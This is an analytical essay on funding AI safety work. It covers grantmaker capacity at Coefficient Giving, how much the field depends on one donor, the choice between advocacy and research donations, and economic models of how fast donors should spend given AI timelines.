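When any one evaluator can get a project funded, unusual ideas have a better chance, but so do harmful ones. If 15 evaluators judged independently and each had a 10% chance of recognizing a strange but excellent project, the chance that at least one would recognize it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. But if each had a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would fund it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Both figures are too high because real evaluators talk to one another and share many opinions. Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto, which is sensible for research that at worst wastes money, but riskier for political campaigns or dangerous biology, where a mistake harms other people.

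### What faster decisions cost

Applicants to the 2026 S-process round waited 161 days. In the earlier model of lead times, that delay takes up about 10% of a project's expected useful time if the median arrival of transformative AI is three years away, but only 2% if it is 15 years away.

The speculation grants give a rough idea of how much is lost by deciding quickly. Between 9% and 18% of the money went beyond what slower evaluators would have given. If that part did half as much good as it could have done elsewhere, the loss was about 4–9% of the total. Paying first and checking later would then be slightly better than waiting five months if the median forecast for transformative AI is three years away, but worse if it is 15 years away. The one-half figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out applicants who take another job while they wait. Counting them would favour speed on any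 timeline.

Short timelines therefore make advance payments more valuable, whether from speculators or direct grantors, because applicants can start work while evaluators are still reading their proposals. Shared applications also become more valuable. Lightcone Commons imported recent proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so those applicants didn't have to start again. Funding in stages helps too, since a funder who commits money for only the first few months can decide quickly and still stop if the project goes badly.

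Quick decisions leave less time to call references, ask what a project would do without the grant, or find out who else is funding it. A funder who skips these checks for a $3,000 grant risks little, but grant size is a poor guide to the possible damage when a project could hurt people outside it, as a badly run lobbying campaign might. Waiting two weeks for a second opinion on such a project would use up less than 1% of its expected useful time, even if the median forecast puts transformative AI three years away.

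## Grantmaker capacity and dependence on one large funder

A funder can get a second opinion on a risky grant in two weeks only if somebody has time to give one. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers were included. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. An early edition of Manifund's funder bulletin lists about 110 AI safety staff at 11 funders, including 70 at Coefficient Giving, but some of the 110 presumably do work other than grantmaking.

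If donors give the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, the 30 to 60 grantmakers in Hazell's estimate will each direct $31–62 million on average. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers.

### Whether the field needs more grantmakers

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued for hiring more grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

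Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter, doubted this. He extrapolated McAleese's count of the field to about 1,400 people and divided it by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker, or about three average-sized organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that it made more sense to count the people who could work in AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

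Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million, including METR and MATS. The fund's temporary evaluators find such organisations in a month or two, so he couldn't see why Coefficient needed more staff to do the same. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. Two of them result from a shortage of staff time. The organisation may be waiting in Coefficient's queue, or it may have found new uses for money too soon after its last grant for anyone to investigate again. Hiring more people wouldn't change the other two, which are that some organisations don't want more of their money to come from one funder, and that some would spend additional money on work below Coefficient's standard.

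Muehlhauser also wants staff for slower work, in which a grantmaker identifies a gap, designs an organisation to fill it and looks for a founder. Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for this. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out that the value of hiring more grantmakers for this work depends mainly on whether the approach succeeds, and said he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it.

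*Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes an encouraging case in which a researcher asked Coefficient for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged him to be more ambitious and eventually gave him and a colleague $1 million. They founded Theorem, which develops tools to prove that software works correctly, and told Mendel they would probably have been less ambitious without the grant. But Mendel chose this example himself, and investors' interest in a company doesn't show that it has made AI safer. Coefficient could answer Scher by listing every organisation it tried to start, including those that never found a founder or later closed.

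The shortage is also partly a result of Coefficient's own hiring standards. Coefficient extended the deadline of its spring 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied, but it told rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500 applications, according to an email one of them posted online. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient keeps its hiring standards high partly because managers have little time to train people. Some readers thought this was a poor reason to leave millions of dollars unspent, and one suggested hiring more managers. Another asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead. Hazell replied that funders had already begun investigating them less thoroughly.

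Most of the people who report a shortage work for Coefficient, used to work there or depend on its money. 80,000 Hours, for example, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. People with these ties are also the most likely to have seen good proposals go unfunded.

### What happened when the technical team tripled

The best evidence that staff numbers limit spending comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. Mendel reported that the team had tripled in a year and its grants had risen from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team believed that the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". If that is right, the larger team made about three times as many excellent grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) later put the totals at $46 million and $157 million.

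The team judged the impact of its own work, and Mendel published that judgement in a recruitment post without any scores. Many of the 2025 grants also had little time to produce results before the post.

Coefficient already has some of the data for a better test. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that its grantmakers practise forecasting the main outcomes of grants they approve. Coefficient could publish how often grants from each year met their forecasts. Since grantmakers can forecast easy outcomes, outside researchers should also rate a random sample of grants without knowing which year each came from.

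Even if quality held up, the additional staff may not have caused all of the growth. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gives several other reasons in his 2026 letter. Better AI had made experimental safety research easier, the team had published a detailed call for proposals, and Coefficient had simplified approval for that call. The team also started from an unusually low level. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to expand technical grants and was catching up. The effect of the additional staff is hard to separate from these other causes, because somebody had to write the call and read the proposals.

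Mendel said the team had only three grant investigators in late 2025. The team made more than 200 grants that year, so if nobody else helped, each investigator handled more than one a week. At that pace, they can't have examined every grant closely, and an extra investigator would probably have been useful.

### What Coefficient Giving changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures exclude biosecurity, so they are easier to compare between years than Manifund's $409 million and $1 billion. They still overstate growth in annual spending if more of the recent grants cover several years. For example, Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received a three-year grant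 of $68 million.

Part of the increase comes from larger grants. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks in 2026, and it encourages strong grantees to ask for more computing power. It has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, so people who know the project well make more of the decisions.

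Coefficient gives two reasons for the hurry. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, because of rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own experience using AI. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donations, and wants organisations to hire and plan now so they can use the money well. A separate team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams spread their grants across different timelines.

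These changes suggest that Coefficient's procedures, and not only its staff numbers, had limited its spending. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but a few months later it was on course to nearly triple. Coefficient had nearly 150 staff at the end of 2024 and planned to hire about 70 in 2026, so its workforce as a whole has almost certainly grown much more slowly than its AI grants. It still calls staff time the main limit on its impact, which may be true of finding founders, since that work is slow.

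Coefficient could check whether faster approval leads to more mistakes by comparing the results of grants made under the old and new rules. It could also have a second team review a few of the largest grants after approval, so the review wouldn't delay anyone.

### How much depends on one source

Coefficient gets most of its money from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. In December 2024, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that organisations it supported often got 80% of their funding from it. He did not show how he reached either number.

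Manifund's funder table allows a newer estimate of Coefficient's share of funding. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the money listed for 2025 and 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. The expected drop depends on other funders' plans. If the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis gave only half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's 2026 share would be about 65%. There seems to be no newer figure for how much individual organisations depend on Coefficient.

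Coefficient directs more money from other donors than it used to. Across all its causes, these donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024 and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025. This protects grantees if Good Ventures runs short of money, but less so if Coefficient makes mistakes, because these donors often follow its advice too.

When Todd wrote, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

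- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that remain even if AI does what people intend, such as whether digital minds are conscious and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- groups from the rationality community, whose members try to improve their reasoning, including the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
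- programmes for high-school students

Todd also described work that Good Ventures funded only partly or not at all. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Technical safety groups such as FAR.AI probably got too little because Coefficient had trouble hiring people to assess them. Coefficient considered most mathematical research on the foundations of rational agency below its standard, and nuclear security was not one of its official causes. Todd guessed that organisations in the neglected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He was an evaluator in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, where he estimated that these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get a grant.

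Some of these gaps have narrowed, thanks to the growth of Coefficient's technical grants, Astralis's work in Asia and Europe, and Longview's fund for digital minds. Moskovitz's gifts to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons also let other people choose some of the grants.

Gaps in political work are harder to close. American 501(c)(3) charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Advocacy organisations with 501(c)(4) status can lobby without limit, but their donors get no tax deduction. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can't contribute to political campaigns and faces tax penalties if it pays directly for lobbying. It may fund a 501(c)(4) organisation's non-partisan work, but must follow special rules to ensure the money goes to that work. Coefficient gave $3 million to one such organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024.

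### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times as much good

In October 2025, Coefficient said it could typically recommend grants to other donors that it believed were "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It mentioned projects that Good Ventures wouldn't fund and policy groups that need donors who suit their politics or their country. It added that other donors might notice opportunities it had missed. It also argued that the field needed more money overall, and estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large.

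Coefficient published no calculation behind the range. It wants to work with more donors, so it has an interest in making such gifts look attractive, although it also had to admit that its own marginal grants were much less effective. The comparison is with those marginal grants, not with Good Ventures' average grant. The range also applies to opportunities that Coefficient recommends, so donors who choose on their own can't assume they will do as well.

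Coefficient also argues that an outside donation can release more of Good Ventures' money. Some grantees limit the share of their budget that comes from one source, so each dollar from someone else may let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere. Suppose a dollar to the grantee does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar is then worth

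v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If v is 1, the outside donor does no better than Good Ventures. The benefit is twice as large when v is 1.5 and five times as large when v is 3. Matching can therefore multiply the value of a gift, but only if the organisation is unusually good.

The range is also a year old. More donors now fund the kinds of work that Good Ventures avoids, which probably lowers the multiple. But Coefficient now spends much more, which may have lowered the value of its own marginal grants, and that would raise the multiple. Todd thought that a donor who helped diversify the income of organisations Good Ventures already funds could do only somewhat better than Good Ventures. He also suggested that small donors support new organisations that need less than $250,000, which a large funder can easily miss, and point them out to Coefficient once they are ready to grow.

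### Research charities or advocacy

*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026) argues that individual donors should move their gifts from research charities to 501(c)(4) advocacy organisations. According to the essay, large funders already support research, but legal limits and concern for their reputation keep many of them out of politics. AI companies can also ignore safety research unless a law requires them to act on it.

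The essay compares the more than $100 million that technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This exaggerates the gap because the first figure covers 11 large companies that lobby about much besides AI. OpenAI's $2.99 million is a fairer comparison, and is still almost ten times what the Action Fund spent. Election funding is also unequal. Leading the Future, a political committee heavily funded by OpenAI's president, has $125 million, while Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic.

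A donor who switches to advocacy gives up the tax deduction. The essay takes someone with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million to a research charity. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, isn't deductible, and the rest saves 35% in federal tax:

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, the donor could give $658,750 to an advocacy group, so each dollar given there has to do about 1.5 times as much good. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction either way, so the two gifts cost them the same. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures.

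The essay found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025, but a commenter named five more above $1 million. The essay's author admitted that searching the list for the word "policy" was a poor method, but replied that the additional recipients all seemed to be 501(c)(3) charities. Another reader said that advocacy groups with charitable status, such as Palisade and PauseAI, also need money. Donations to these groups are tax-deductible.

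Lobbyists are also hard to evaluate because much of their work happens in private. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* asks for help because it is hard to judge how effective the groups are and how much they need money. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the Center for AI Policy's closure partly to its own hiring mistakes and partly to funders who set too high a bar for advocacy.

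Secrecy about donors may also damage the AI safety cause, because an organisation that demands openness from AI companies is easy to criticise if it hides its own funders. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

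A donor with a trusted political adviser can probably find advocacy gifts that clear the 1.5 threshold, because few large funders compete for them. Without such an adviser, a donor risks paying for work that achieves nothing or provokes opponents, and may do better giving to a charity whose research or public campaigns the donor can inspect.

### Whether grantmakers need experience of the work

Mendel looks for people who could succeed as researchers. He was previously a researcher at Apollo Research, according to Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*. A colleague wrote that without him, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else on the team knew those areas as well. One critic thought Coefficient still neglected the hardest parts of alignment because most of its grantmakers didn't understand them deeply enough to recognise good work.

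But Muehlhauser has hired four generalists during or soon after university, and says they all directed a lot of money and contributed to strategy within 18 months. Another commenter pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Expert grantmakers may favour the approach they used to work on, and every good researcher who becomes a grantmaker leaves a research job that is hard to fill.

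How much experience a grantmaker needs depends on the grant. Someone who has never done research can check whether an established fellowship has spent its money well, but will struggle to judge a new mathematical approach to alignment. A researcher who has never worked in a legislature may struggle just as much to judge a lobbying plan. Funders can pay outside reviewers for expertise they lack, which a commenter described as standard practice in other fields. Coefficient's critic suggested giving budgets to experienced researchers who don't want to leave their jobs. Funders could also have generalists and specialists score the same proposals, then check a few years later whose scores were more accurate.

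### One expert team or several

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argues for more large funders. At present, one programme officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He also thinks that one funder is rarely good at judging both $100,000 experiments and $100 million expansions, and that a scandal at a dominant funder would harm the whole field.

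Lewars doubts that any large organisation can more than double its grants from year to year. Coefficient's AI grants are more than doubling in 2026, although its total giving across all causes may not be. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could benefit from greater funder diversity, and he acknowledges this conflict of interest.

Lewars also considers objections to his view. New foundations might poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, make worse decisions at first, and duplicate other funders' grants. Having more funders also gives a harmful project more chances to find a supporter. He replies that there would be fewer than 15 funders of comparable size, and that they could consult each other before making a dangerous grant.

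Suppose a field has one funder, which rejects 30% of good projects and accepts 5% of harmful ones. Adding a second funder with the same error rates and independent judgment would cut the share of good projects that get nothing from 30% to 9%, but raise the share of harmful projects that get money from 5% to 9.75%. With equal numbers of good and harmful proposals, the second funder is an improvement unless the harm from a harmful project is more than 4.4 times the benefit from a good one. The field gains much less if the second funder hires people with the same training and friends as the first, because it will tend to reject the same good projects.

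## Models of how fast to spend

Each large AI safety funder must decide how much to give this year and how much to keep. Invested money usually grows, so a donor who waits can give more later. But if transformative AI arrives in the meantime, any money left over may be useless for making it safe. Two models estimate the best spending rate given this tradeoff. In Michael Dickens's model, it never exceeds 5% of the fund per year, while in Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's, it ranges from about 5% to 35%.

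### Patient philanthropy

The best-known case for waiting is *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), by the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. It argues that patient donors, who value future benefits about as much as present ones, should usually invest most of their money. This approach became known as patient philanthropy.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for the best spending rate of a donor who has no other funders to consider. As a yearly share of the money left, it is

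α = (γr − r + δ)/γ

Here r is the return on investments after inflation, and δ is the rate at which the donor discounts future benefits. The exponent γ plays the same role as η in the earlier discussion of diminishing returns, so γ = 1 means logarithmic returns. If r is 5% and γ is 2, a donor who discounts at 5% spends 5% of the fund each year, and the fund stays the same size. A donor who doesn't discount at all spends 2.5%, so the fund grows.

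A patient donor should wait even longer if less patient donors support the same cause. In Trammell's simplest equilibrium, the impatient donor pays for everything until some date, and the patient donor pays for everything after that. With equal funds, logarithmic returns and discount rates of 5% and 1%, the formulas give a date about 24 years away. In an online discussion of *The case for ignoring the world’s current*, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor might wait about fifty years before joining one typical donor of equal wealth. For a cause as broad as raising human consumption, he suggested a thousand years, but said the fund would probably not last that long.

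Waiting is better than spending now only if the money keeps growing, stays under the control of people who share the donor's aims, and can still do good when they spend it. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* mentions that the last condition could fail if humanity destroys itself first or if people become so rich that the gift adds little. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

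Short timelines threaten the last condition. In Trammell's formula, a yearly chance that money becomes useless acts like a discount rate, even for a donor who values future people as much as present ones. With logarithmic returns the formula reduces to α = δ, so this donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the chance that transformative AI arrives that year. If that chance is constant, the share is 21% for a median arrival three years away, 13% for five years and 4.5% for fifteen. The investment return does not affect this share because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes the donor richer later, and with logarithmic returns the two effects cancel.

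The word "patient" can therefore mislead. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* proposes calling people patient if they think the community should save more than it does now. By that definition, a donor who wants to spend 13% of a fund each year and keep the other 87% invested is impatient if the community currently spends less than 13%.

### A two-period example

A smaller example shows how quickly the best amount to spend now can change. A donor has a budget of 1, spends s now and invests the rest, which grows by 50% before a second period. With probability p, transformative AI arrives before the second period and the savings do no good. The donor's score is the square root of total spending by the time AI arrives, so spending the whole budget now scores 1.

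If AI arrives late, total spending is s + 1.5(1 − s), or 1.5 − 0.5s. Expected success is therefore

E = p√s + (1 − p)√(1.5 − 0.5s)

Spending a little more now helps if AI arrives early, but reduces the total by half as much if it arrives late. At the best s, the two effects balance:

p/√s = 0.5(1 − p)/√(1.5 − 0.5s)

Solving for s gives

s = 1.5 / (0.5 + ((1 − p)/2p)²)

| Chance of early arrival, p | Best share to spend now, s |
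|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| One third or more | 1 |

The donor should spend everything once p reaches one third, because at s = 1 the two square roots are equal and the condition becomes p = 0.5(1 − p). Any other smooth curve with diminishing returns gives the same threshold, provided that only total spending matters. For other growth rates g, the donor should save something only if g is greater than p/(1 − p).

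At 7% a year, money takes about six years to grow by 50%, so p is roughly the chance of arrival within six years. If money for safety became useless once AI could replace software engineers, a donor who shared Halstead's 60% forecast for January 2030 should spend everything now. A donor who expects AGI around 2050 would save most of the budget.

Small errors cost little. When p is 0.2, the best plan scores 1.04, while spending everything now scores 1 and saving everything scores 0.98.

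The example also assumes that the field can use the budget equally well whether it is spent all at once or over several years. If each period's spending instead has its own square-root returns, and success is the sum of the two results, the best s falls from 1 to 0.6 at p = 1/3 and rises from 0.33 to 0.51 at p = 0.2. A limit on how much the field can absorb at once is therefore a reason to spread spending out, which can mean spending more or less now.

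### Dickens's model

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) uses a model to check the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive sooner. The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, the median amount of safety research needed, the median arrival date, and the uncertainty about each of those two medians. Each decade for two centuries, the donors choose how much to spend. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research. If they have paid for enough by then, they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

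In symbols, the donors choose the schedule that maximises

Σ P(AGI arrives in decade t) × P(research by t is enough) × log(money left at t)

The arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions. These have long tails, so a forecaster with a median of 30 years might still consider 300 years possible.

| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
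| About 30 years away | Peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Even with a median AI timeline of ten years, donors would spend only about half of their starting capital in the first decade. This makes sense only because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes the entire budget at once.

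The treatment of leftover money is also the weakest part of the model. It values humanity's survival only by what donors can buy afterwards. Because the score is logarithmic and extinction scores zero, the value of survival also depends on the unit of money. For a $4 billion fund, losing half the money reduces the score by 3% if the unit is a dollar and by 8% if it is a million dollars. Dickens calls the model a toy, and its most reliable result is the one he was looking for, that earlier arrival favours faster spending.

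### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, divide spending between research and influence. Research includes knowledge and skilled people. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. Let M be the money available, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence, with x_R and x_I the yearly spending on each. With the main estimates filled in and money in millions of dollars, the stocks change each year by

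M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The fund starts at $4 billion. Its growth rate r begins at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5% over about ten years. The exponent 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research. Old research becomes about 3% less useful each year, while influence has a half-life of less than three years. Influence also gets more expensive as competitors appear. The factor c measures how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It was 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02.

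The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, S, which determines the probability Q that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year:

S = (wR^ρ + (1 − w)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here w is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Q follows an S-shaped curve, with l setting its steepness and S₀ the level of preparedness at which success is as likely as failure. The donors maximise

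U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t and the 2% discount covers other disasters. Money left over at the end is worth nothing.

The table gives the best spending rate, averaged over 2022–2030, and the gain over spending 4% every year. An easier problem starts with a higher chance of success and has a steeper curve. The article gives different rates in different places for two of the hard cases, so the table shows ranges for them.

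| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

The S-shaped curve explains the bottom row. When the problem is hard, a little preparation achieves almost nothing, so donors with decades to spare should save until they can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, donors don't have time to save. In most cases, Cook and Corlouer found no reason for someone with short timelines to save for the chance that AGI arrives late.

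The percentages are less exact than they look. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The program also doesn't always find the best schedule. When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. The best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few random samples, but these results deserve more weight than the 35%, because a donor has to choose one rate without knowing which inputs are right.

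### Why the answers differ

Different assumptions about when transformative AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the two models. When the median arrival date is about a decade away or less, the best spending rate is 5% in Dickens's model and 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's. When the median is around 2050, the best rates are 3% and roughly 5–15%.

The value of leftover money is probably the most important difference between the models, since removing it from Dickens's model greatly increased spending. In Dickens's model, donors can also turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose little by saving to spend heavily later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spending a lot at once is wasteful, and influence becomes more expensive every year. If the median date for transformative AI is eight years away, the logarithmic rule gives only 8% a year, so most of the 25–35% must come from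 features that the rule leaves out, such as the rising price of influence.

A donor can therefore choose between the models partly based on what the money is for. Someone who would happily give to global health after a safe transition has a reason to save more of it, but someone whose fund exists only to reduce risks from AI does not, unless money can later buy AI labour to do the research. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* disputes that idea.

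### Testing the assumptions

Both models treat all donors as one. This matters because, as Trammell's work shows, separate donors respond to each other. If the field should spend 10% of its money this year, and donors with 90% of the money spend only 5% of theirs, the remaining donors would have to spend 55% of theirs to make up the difference. If the large donors spent 12%, the others should spend nothing. A small donor should therefore consider how much other donors are spending before copying the best rate for the whole field.

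Neither model limits how much money grantmakers can handle, except through the diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's. Returns may diminish less sharply than in that model. With an exponent of 0.3, a field that triples its research spending gets only 1.39 times as much new research per year. Coefficient Giving's technical team believes it tripled its grants without losing impact per dollar. If the whole field could do the same, the exponent would be close to 1 and the best spending rate would be higher. The exponent is also fixed, although a new training programme might create better uses for money two years later.

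The models also make simple assumptions about investment. Dickens assumes a constant rate of return. Cook and Corlouer let the growth rate decline smoothly in their main model, but money still grows in proportion to what donors already have, so the model excludes new billionaire donors. They tried adding new donors and doubted that it would change the recommendations much. Their model also leaves out most research by universities and companies, which they consider its biggest weakness for long timelines.

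In Cook and Corlouer's second model, donors build up people, skills, trust and money, then use them for direct work that soon goes out of date. Oddly, in every case the heaviest use begins after the most likely arrival date of transformative AI. Waiting is better in the model because the stock of these resources grows by 40% a year at first and by 20% later, faster than the chance of arrival falls.

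This result is less absurd than it sounds, because the most likely date in a log-normal forecast comes well before the median. The second model's earliest forecast gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040, which puts the most likely date around 2024. The result still depends on growth that no donor can count on. Dickens had a similar problem with a version that used labour instead of money. With a 20% yearly return on recruiting and a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, leaving an even chance that AGI would arrive first. He wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly.

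Cook and Corlouer found that being able to spend 10% of the fund during a clear six-month warning before AGI raised expected success by 36%. It also raised the best spending rate before the warning, although the possibility of a warning might seem a reason to keep a reserve. This is probably because they expected very poor returns to last-minute research, with an exponent of 0.05. At that exponent, a reserve one-tenth as large would produce research at 89% of the speed, so there is little point in saving a lot for the warning period.

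### Inputs that have changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's shortest forecast had a median eight years away, so even the 2030 column is based on too long a timeline for donors who now expect transformative AI within about three years. The 2050 column is still the closest match for donors who agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

The starting fund has changed even more. Cook and Corlouer based their $4 billion on the $32.3 billion that donors in effective altruism held. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, which collapsed weeks after they published. Without his money, the community's wealth had grown by about 6% a year since 2015, far below the 20% in their main estimate.

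Since then, shares in AI companies have created much larger fortunes. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Only some of that would fund AI safety, and the listings might not go as planned.

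In Cook and Corlouer's model, a fund ten times as large should spend a much higher share each year, because it can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve sooner. Its expected success also roughly doubles, from 0.32 to 0.67. Faster growth also raises the best spending rate, unlike in the two-period example. Trammell's formula helps explain the conflict. Faster growth favours saving when returns to spending diminish slowly (γ below 1), but it favours spending sooner when they diminish quickly (γ above 1), because a donor who expects to be much richer later can afford to spend more today.

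The price of influence may be rising too. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028, because officials are forming their views on AI and candidates are choosing what to campaign on. The essay asks for donations and doesn't estimate how fast these opportunities are disappearing. But Leading the Future's $125 million fits the argument, since an advocacy group now has to compete with far more money than it did in 2022.

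### AI company shares as a hedge

Donors who hold AI shares may become richer as transformative AI approaches. Some people consider this a reason to keep the shares, a strategy called mission hedging. *AI stocks could crash* explains that the aim is to have more money if AI progress is faster than expected and less if it is slower.

For example, a donor might have $1 billion and consider fast and slow AI progress equally likely. An ordinary portfolio would grow to $1.2 billion in both cases. AI shares would have the same average return, but would grow to $2 billion if progress is fast and shrink to $0.4 billion if it is slow. If the value of grants rises with the logarithm of spending, and twice as much is at stake if progress is fast, the best choice is to put half the fund in AI shares. The donor would then have $1.6 billion in the fast case and $0.8 billion in the slow one. Putting everything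 in AI shares would be worse than owning none. If the stakes were the same in both cases, the best choice would be to own no AI shares.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, also by Dickens, compares three assets: one the donor already holds and wants to sell, the ordinary investment with the best return for its risk, and one tied to AI progress. Hedging looks better if the AI asset is especially volatile and closely follows AI progress, and if the ordinary investment's returns are only modest. But faster progress might make extra research money less valuable, because it reduces the chance of finishing enough research in time. In that case, a donor should want more money when progress is slow.

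In the two-period example, investment growth also helps only if it comes before transformative AI. If AI shares were certain to triple before the second period, the donor should save something unless the chance of AI arriving early were at least two thirds. But if the price jumps only when transformative AI arrives, the gain comes too late to pay for safety work. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell quickly, and grantees need time to use the money.

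A company's share price can also fall without any change in timelines, for example if competitors take its customers. When Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, so many kept them that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted, according to *Most donors get risk wrong*. Keeping the shares has paid off so far, but *Most donors get risk wrong* calls it extremely risky. Donors who already hold most of their wealth in one AI company probably have more of this hedge than they need. They can sell part of their holding and still benefit if the company does well.

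### Why today's spending rate is unknown

Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that donors spent at most 3% of their AI safety money a year. For the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, they assumed that a sixth of its roughly $17.8 billion was for AI safety. The $80 million it spent on AI in 2021 was just under 3% of that sixth.

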